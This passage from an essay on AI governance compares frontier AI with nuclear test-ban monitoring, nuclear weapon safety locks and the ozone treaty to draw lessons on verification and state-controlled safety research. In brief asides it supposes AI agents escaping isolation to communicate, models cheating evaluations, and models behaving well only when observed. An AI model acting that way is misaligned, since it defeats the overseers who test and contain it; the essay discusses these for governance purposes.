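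Accident reports are also fairly safe to exchange. OpenAI could tell a Chinese developer that its supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate, and explain which precaution would have stopped them, without revealing how it trained the model. A government might worry that such a report exposes a weakness in its own systems, so it should fix the weakness before sending the report.

Sharing evaluations requires more care. Two countries can agree on how to run a trial with novices in a laboratory, how many participants it needs and how to treat a model that cheats. Sharing the questions in a biological or cyber test is riskier, because a rival, or anyone who steals them from the rival, could learn what an attacker would need to know. Exact scores also reveal how far ahead a country is. Governments could share the methods and report only whether a model passed a common threshold.

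Security research is a difficult case. Better protection for model weights in China would help stop criminals and terrorists from stealing them, which is good for everyone, but it would also hinder American spies, who might otherwise be the first to learn that a Chinese project had become dangerous. A safety researcher and an intelligence officer could reasonably disagree about whether to help. Alignment methods raise a similar conflict when they make a model more useful. Researchers who hope to collaborate across the two countries therefore have a reason to choose problems whose solutions mainly prevent accidents, and to agree with their government, before they have results, on what they may publish.

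## What earlier technologies show about state control and safety research

Governments have not yet verified compliance with an AI treaty, but they have banned nuclear tests, kept nuclear weapon designs secret and phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Historians can now see who paid for the technical work in each case, who used it and how long that took.

### The nuclear test ban

In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, largely because fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed scientists and the public. Explosions in the air or the sea are fairly easy to detect. A test deep underground may release no fallout, so monitors have to rely on its seismic waves and distinguish them from those of an earthquake.

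Before the talks, Eastern and Western experts met in Geneva to work out how to do this. They had data from only one underground nuclear test, the American Rainier explosion of September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, about a ninth of the Hiroshima bomb's.

Their method relied on the direction the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock in all directions, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground rises first at some stations and sinks first at others. The experts proposed about 170 monitoring posts and expected them to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. But weak waves emerge gradually from background noise, and often nobody can tell whether the first movement was up or down. As Richards and Zavales recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), American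 tests that October suggested that the network's limit would be closer to 20 kilotons.

Small explosions are also harder to identify because small earthquakes are so common. In late 1959, American and Soviet scientists used data from the same explosions to estimate the magnitude M that a bomb of Y kilotons would produce. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the Americans derived M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviets excluded some readings, recalculated others, and derived M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons but differ by about half a unit at 1 kiloton. Using their own formulas, the Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion, and the Soviets estimated 3,000.

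Later measurements allow a rough check. *Identifying Seismic Events*, from a 1988 report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, gives log N = 7.47 − 0.9m, where N is the number of earthquakes a year above magnitude m. The table applies it to both 1959 formulas and to the relations seismologists later found at the main American and Soviet test sites.

| Source of the estimate | Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | Stronger earthquakes a year |
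|---|---|---|
| American scientists, 1959 | 3.65 | 15,300 |
| Soviet scientists, 1959 | 4.20 | 4,900 |
| Nevada, later data | 3.92 | 8,700 |
| Main Soviet site, later data | 4.45 | 2,900 |

The figure for the Soviet site is close to what the Soviet delegation claimed, although the Soviet Union had not yet conducted an underground nuclear test. The Americans had generalised from Nevada, where an explosion of the same size produces a weaker signal. Their caution was still partly justified, because a state that wanted to cheat could look for soft ground to muffle a test.

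Each scientist's position matched his nationality, but Barth found no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans had orders to disagree. The data were uncertain enough for honest people to side with their governments. But the American physicists Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who supported one, both defended the new theory of decoupling, which held that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker.

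These doubts led the United States government to spend much more on seismology. National support for basic seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. In 1959, a government panel outlined annual budgets of about $18 million for better instruments and research, and the government provided the money. The resulting programme, Vela Uniform, included a network of about 125 standard stations, most of them abroad. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the United States presented the network to host countries as basic research without fully disclosing its surveillance purpose. The network's records also helped geologists develop the theory of plate tectonics.

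The seismic research came too late to produce a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. Kennedy wanted 8 to 10 inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. That summer they settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on conditions that included a large underground test programme and better monitoring. Seismologists hired to help police a ban therefore spent the following decades observing explosions that the treaty allowed, which gave them far more data than the negotiators had.

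They also found a better way to identify explosions. An earthquake usually involves a much larger area of rock than an explosion does, and it sends out stronger long waves along the Earth's surface. If two events produce equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the one with much weaker surface waves is probably an explosion. In Nevada, the surface waves from earthquakes were on average more than six times as large as those from explosions. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, and that the 170-post network, which nobody built, would have done about ten times better than that standard.

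Governments did not open a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty for signature until 1996, after more than 1,500 underground tests. The difficulty of detecting such tests with seismology can explain only the first few years of that delay. Governments' decision to negotiate had made research on detection much more valuable, but even good research could not make them sign a treaty.

The treaty has not entered into force, and a dispute in 2026 shows why detection research remains useful. In February, the United States accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. The treaty's monitoring organisation, CTBTO (2026), confirmed two very small seismic events that day, but its network can identify only nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Norwegian institute NORSAR estimated the events at 3 to 15 tonnes and could not rule out small earthquakes, according to JIIA's *Allegations of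 a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). If they were explosions and a cavity had weakened the signals a hundredfold, the true yields would have been 300 to 1,500 tonnes. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, thinks the dispute is hard to resolve without on-site inspections. The United States has since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect tests muffled by a cavity, as Trevithick reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

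### Safety devices for nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for safety research inside a state-run AI project. The government owned the technology, classified much of the research and was the only customer for it.

In 1961, a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Both bombs were set to "safe", but the impact moved a switch in one of them to "armed". Sandia, the government laboratory that investigated, concluded that the bomb could have detonated if the crash had not also damaged the switch's contacts. Sandia's report became public more than half a century later and appears in the National Security Archive's *Multi-Megaton Bomb Was Virtually "Armed" When It Crashed to Earth* (2014).

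The government quickly adopted one safety device, a coded lock that would stop anyone without the code from using a nuclear weapon. Sandia had shown Congress a prototype by spring 1961. The Joint Chiefs doubted that any single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. But Kennedy worried that an ally might seize one of the American weapons stationed in Europe, or that a disturbed soldier might fire one. He halted further shipments to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962, he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces, and asked for extra money to pay for them (The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962)). The project received the highest national priority in March 1963 (President and the Bomb's *Document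 Library*).

Protection against accidents took much longer. In 1968, a military committee issued new safety criteria, and Sandia's engineers spent the next four years working out how to meet them. *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments*, a Sandia report from 1972, describes the aim as preventing any significant nuclear explosion, normally one equivalent to more than 4 pounds of TNT, except in intended use. The engineers' design puts the parts that set off the warhead behind an electrical barrier. "Strong links" in the barrier let power through only after a distinctive signal that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. "Weak links" fail early in a fire, so that the weapon stops working before the barrier fails.

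The first bombs with this design entered service in 1976, but older weapons that failed the 1968 criteria stayed on high alert until 1990. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, wanted to retrofit or retire them. Some of his fellow executives feared that a retrofit would amount to admitting Sandia had been wrong about safety for years. They also refused to spend research money on bombs already in the stockpile, and Sandia could not force the armed services to change their weapons. Between 1975 and 1990, the laboratory's engineers briefed more than 5,000 people, using burned circuit boards to show that fire can create unintended electrical connections.

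Suppose, for illustration, that the old weapons had a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing an accidental nuclear explosion. The risk over the 18 years between the report and the end of the alert would then have been about 1.8 percent. Taking the weapons off alert nine years earlier would have halved that risk without requiring any new invention.

Secrecy, cost, pride and the military's preference for readiness all contributed to the delay. Secrecy also kept the evidence from most of the people who might have objected. William Stevens, a former Sandia official, wrote a detailed history of the safety effort in 2001, but the National Security Archive (2022) did not obtain its release until two decades later.

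State ownership therefore made the value of technical work depend on what the president or the armed services wanted. In the earlier notation, q, the chance that somebody adopts a safety method, was close to 1 for locks after Kennedy's order and close to 0 for retrofits for most of two decades. The locks may also have been adopted more readily because they strengthened the president's own control over soldiers and allies. Divided keys for an AI project would have to restrain the president, which the locks did not do.

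Engineers also had to show that their design worked without detonating bombs to test it. To be 95 percent confident from tests alone that fewer than one accident in a million would cause a nuclear explosion, they would need about 3 million simulated accidents without a failure. Jason Weaver, a Sandia engineer, explains that they instead derive claims such as "one in one million" from passive safety features and limited non-nuclear testing. This is similar to a safety case for AI, except that engineers know the temperature at which a weak link fails, while nobody has a comparable figure for a model's honesty.

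### The ozone treaty

In the 1970s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Scholars disagree about whether the treaty led to the development of substitutes for CFCs or was itself made possible by them.

Before governments signed the treaty, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had already found the chemical that became the leading substitute. According to Dialogue Earth, it identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The company applied for more than 20 further patents on alternatives immediately before and after the signing. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of a market for a billion pounds of substitutes. On this account, DuPont could support regulation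 because it had substitutes to sell.

But a patent doesn't show that a company can make a chemical cheaply and safely enough to replace CFCs everywhere. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2021), the economist Eugenie Dugoua compared patents and scientific articles on 14 possible substitutes with those on molecules that had similar uses but no connection to the ozone problem. Relative to that group, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent and articles by 500 percent after countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, a summary of her findings for policymakers, adds that the production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade.

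Her comparison rules out a general boom in chemistry as the cause. It is less able to separate the effect of the treaty from that of growing alarm about the ozone hole, which scientists had reported in 1985. That alarm would also have encouraged work on substitutes but not on the other molecules. Even so, an increase of this size is hard to reconcile with the claim that the technical problem was already solved when governments signed the treaty.

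The rough order was therefore a promising chemical, a modest treaty, a great deal of research and then stricter limits. The 1987 treaty required industrial countries to cut CFCs by only about half. Falkner (2005) calls it a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and argues that later developments helped transform it. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Each limit gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, and better substitutes made the next limit easier to accept.

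The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for political control that makes technical work more valuable. It restricted CFCs but let companies keep selling refrigerators, which created a market for substitutes. A rule that bans unsafe AI models and allows safe ones could create a similar market for alignment methods, whereas a halt to all frontier development would leave companies with no new frontier models to sell while it lasted. Such a rule would also require officials to identify which models are unsafe. Officials can test for CFCs in a laboratory, but no one yet has a test that distinguishes an aligned model from one that behaves well only when observed.

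The HFCs used as substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy group, reports that by 2015 governments were asking whether replacements for HFCs would be available in sufficient quantity, at a reasonable price and without a few companies controlling the patents. An AI rule based on measuring one danger could similarly lead developers to use methods that create another.

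### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI resembles each of these technologies in some respects, but none in all.

| | Nuclear tests | Weapon safety | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | Usually, from abroad | No | Yes, in products and the air | Large data centres, but hardly what runs in them |
| How fast did it change? | An explosion's signal stayed the same | Weapons served for decades | Companies replaced most CFCs in about ten years | New models every few months |
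| Who owned it? | States | One state | Companies | Mostly companies |
| Could anyone measure the danger in advance? | Yes, for fallout | Partly, from near misses | Yes, for ozone loss | Only for some dangers |

Comparing AI to the test ban makes AI control look easier than it is, especially when it comes to detecting violations. For three decades, the United States monitored Soviet nuclear tests from outside the country, because seismic waves cross borders. A training run produces no such signal, so verifying an AI agreement would require far more cooperation from the state under inspection.

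Seismologists also had time, because a 5-kiloton explosion in a given rock kept producing the same waves while they improved their methods. They reached the standard that the United States wanted about five years after the 1963 treaty. AI algorithms improve so quickly that a verification method could be obsolete before negotiators agreed that it worked. But rapid change could also help a good safety method spread quickly without retrofits, if companies replace their models every few months and withdraw the old ones. The new weapon safety design reached new bombs in about four years, and the long delay affected only old ones.

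The ozone case may be most misleading as a guide to how much warning governments will get of AI harms. CFCs damaged the ozone layer gradually, so governments could measure the damage, adopt a weak rule and tighten the rule later. That approach suits AI harms that grow slowly or appear first as small incidents. It could fail completely if the first clear evidence of losing control of a model is a catastrophe.

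*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for guidance on governing AI. The historian Niall Ferguson considers the AI race between the United States and China the most dangerous arms race in history and warns that, as with nuclear weapons, its dangers will not go away by themselves.

Others think the nuclear comparison does harm. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology. The article argues that the comparison leads people to expect too much control over the spread of models and emphasises weapons over AI's economic uses. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes a similar concern that nuclear analogies distract from new frameworks for what is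 unique about AI.

The objection is strong against plans to copy a whole institution, such as an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It is weaker against narrower lessons, such as the finding that experts interpret uncertain data in line with their governments' positions. That finding doesn't depend on what a technology is used for. The objection applies only partly to the ozone treaty, because CFCs, like AI, were commercial products with many uses.

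Three cases are too few to show how often state control helps safety research, and luck influenced at least one. If the switch contacts in the Goldsboro bomb had survived the crash, people would remember the American weapons programme mainly for the accident, and the locks that followed would seem to have come too late.
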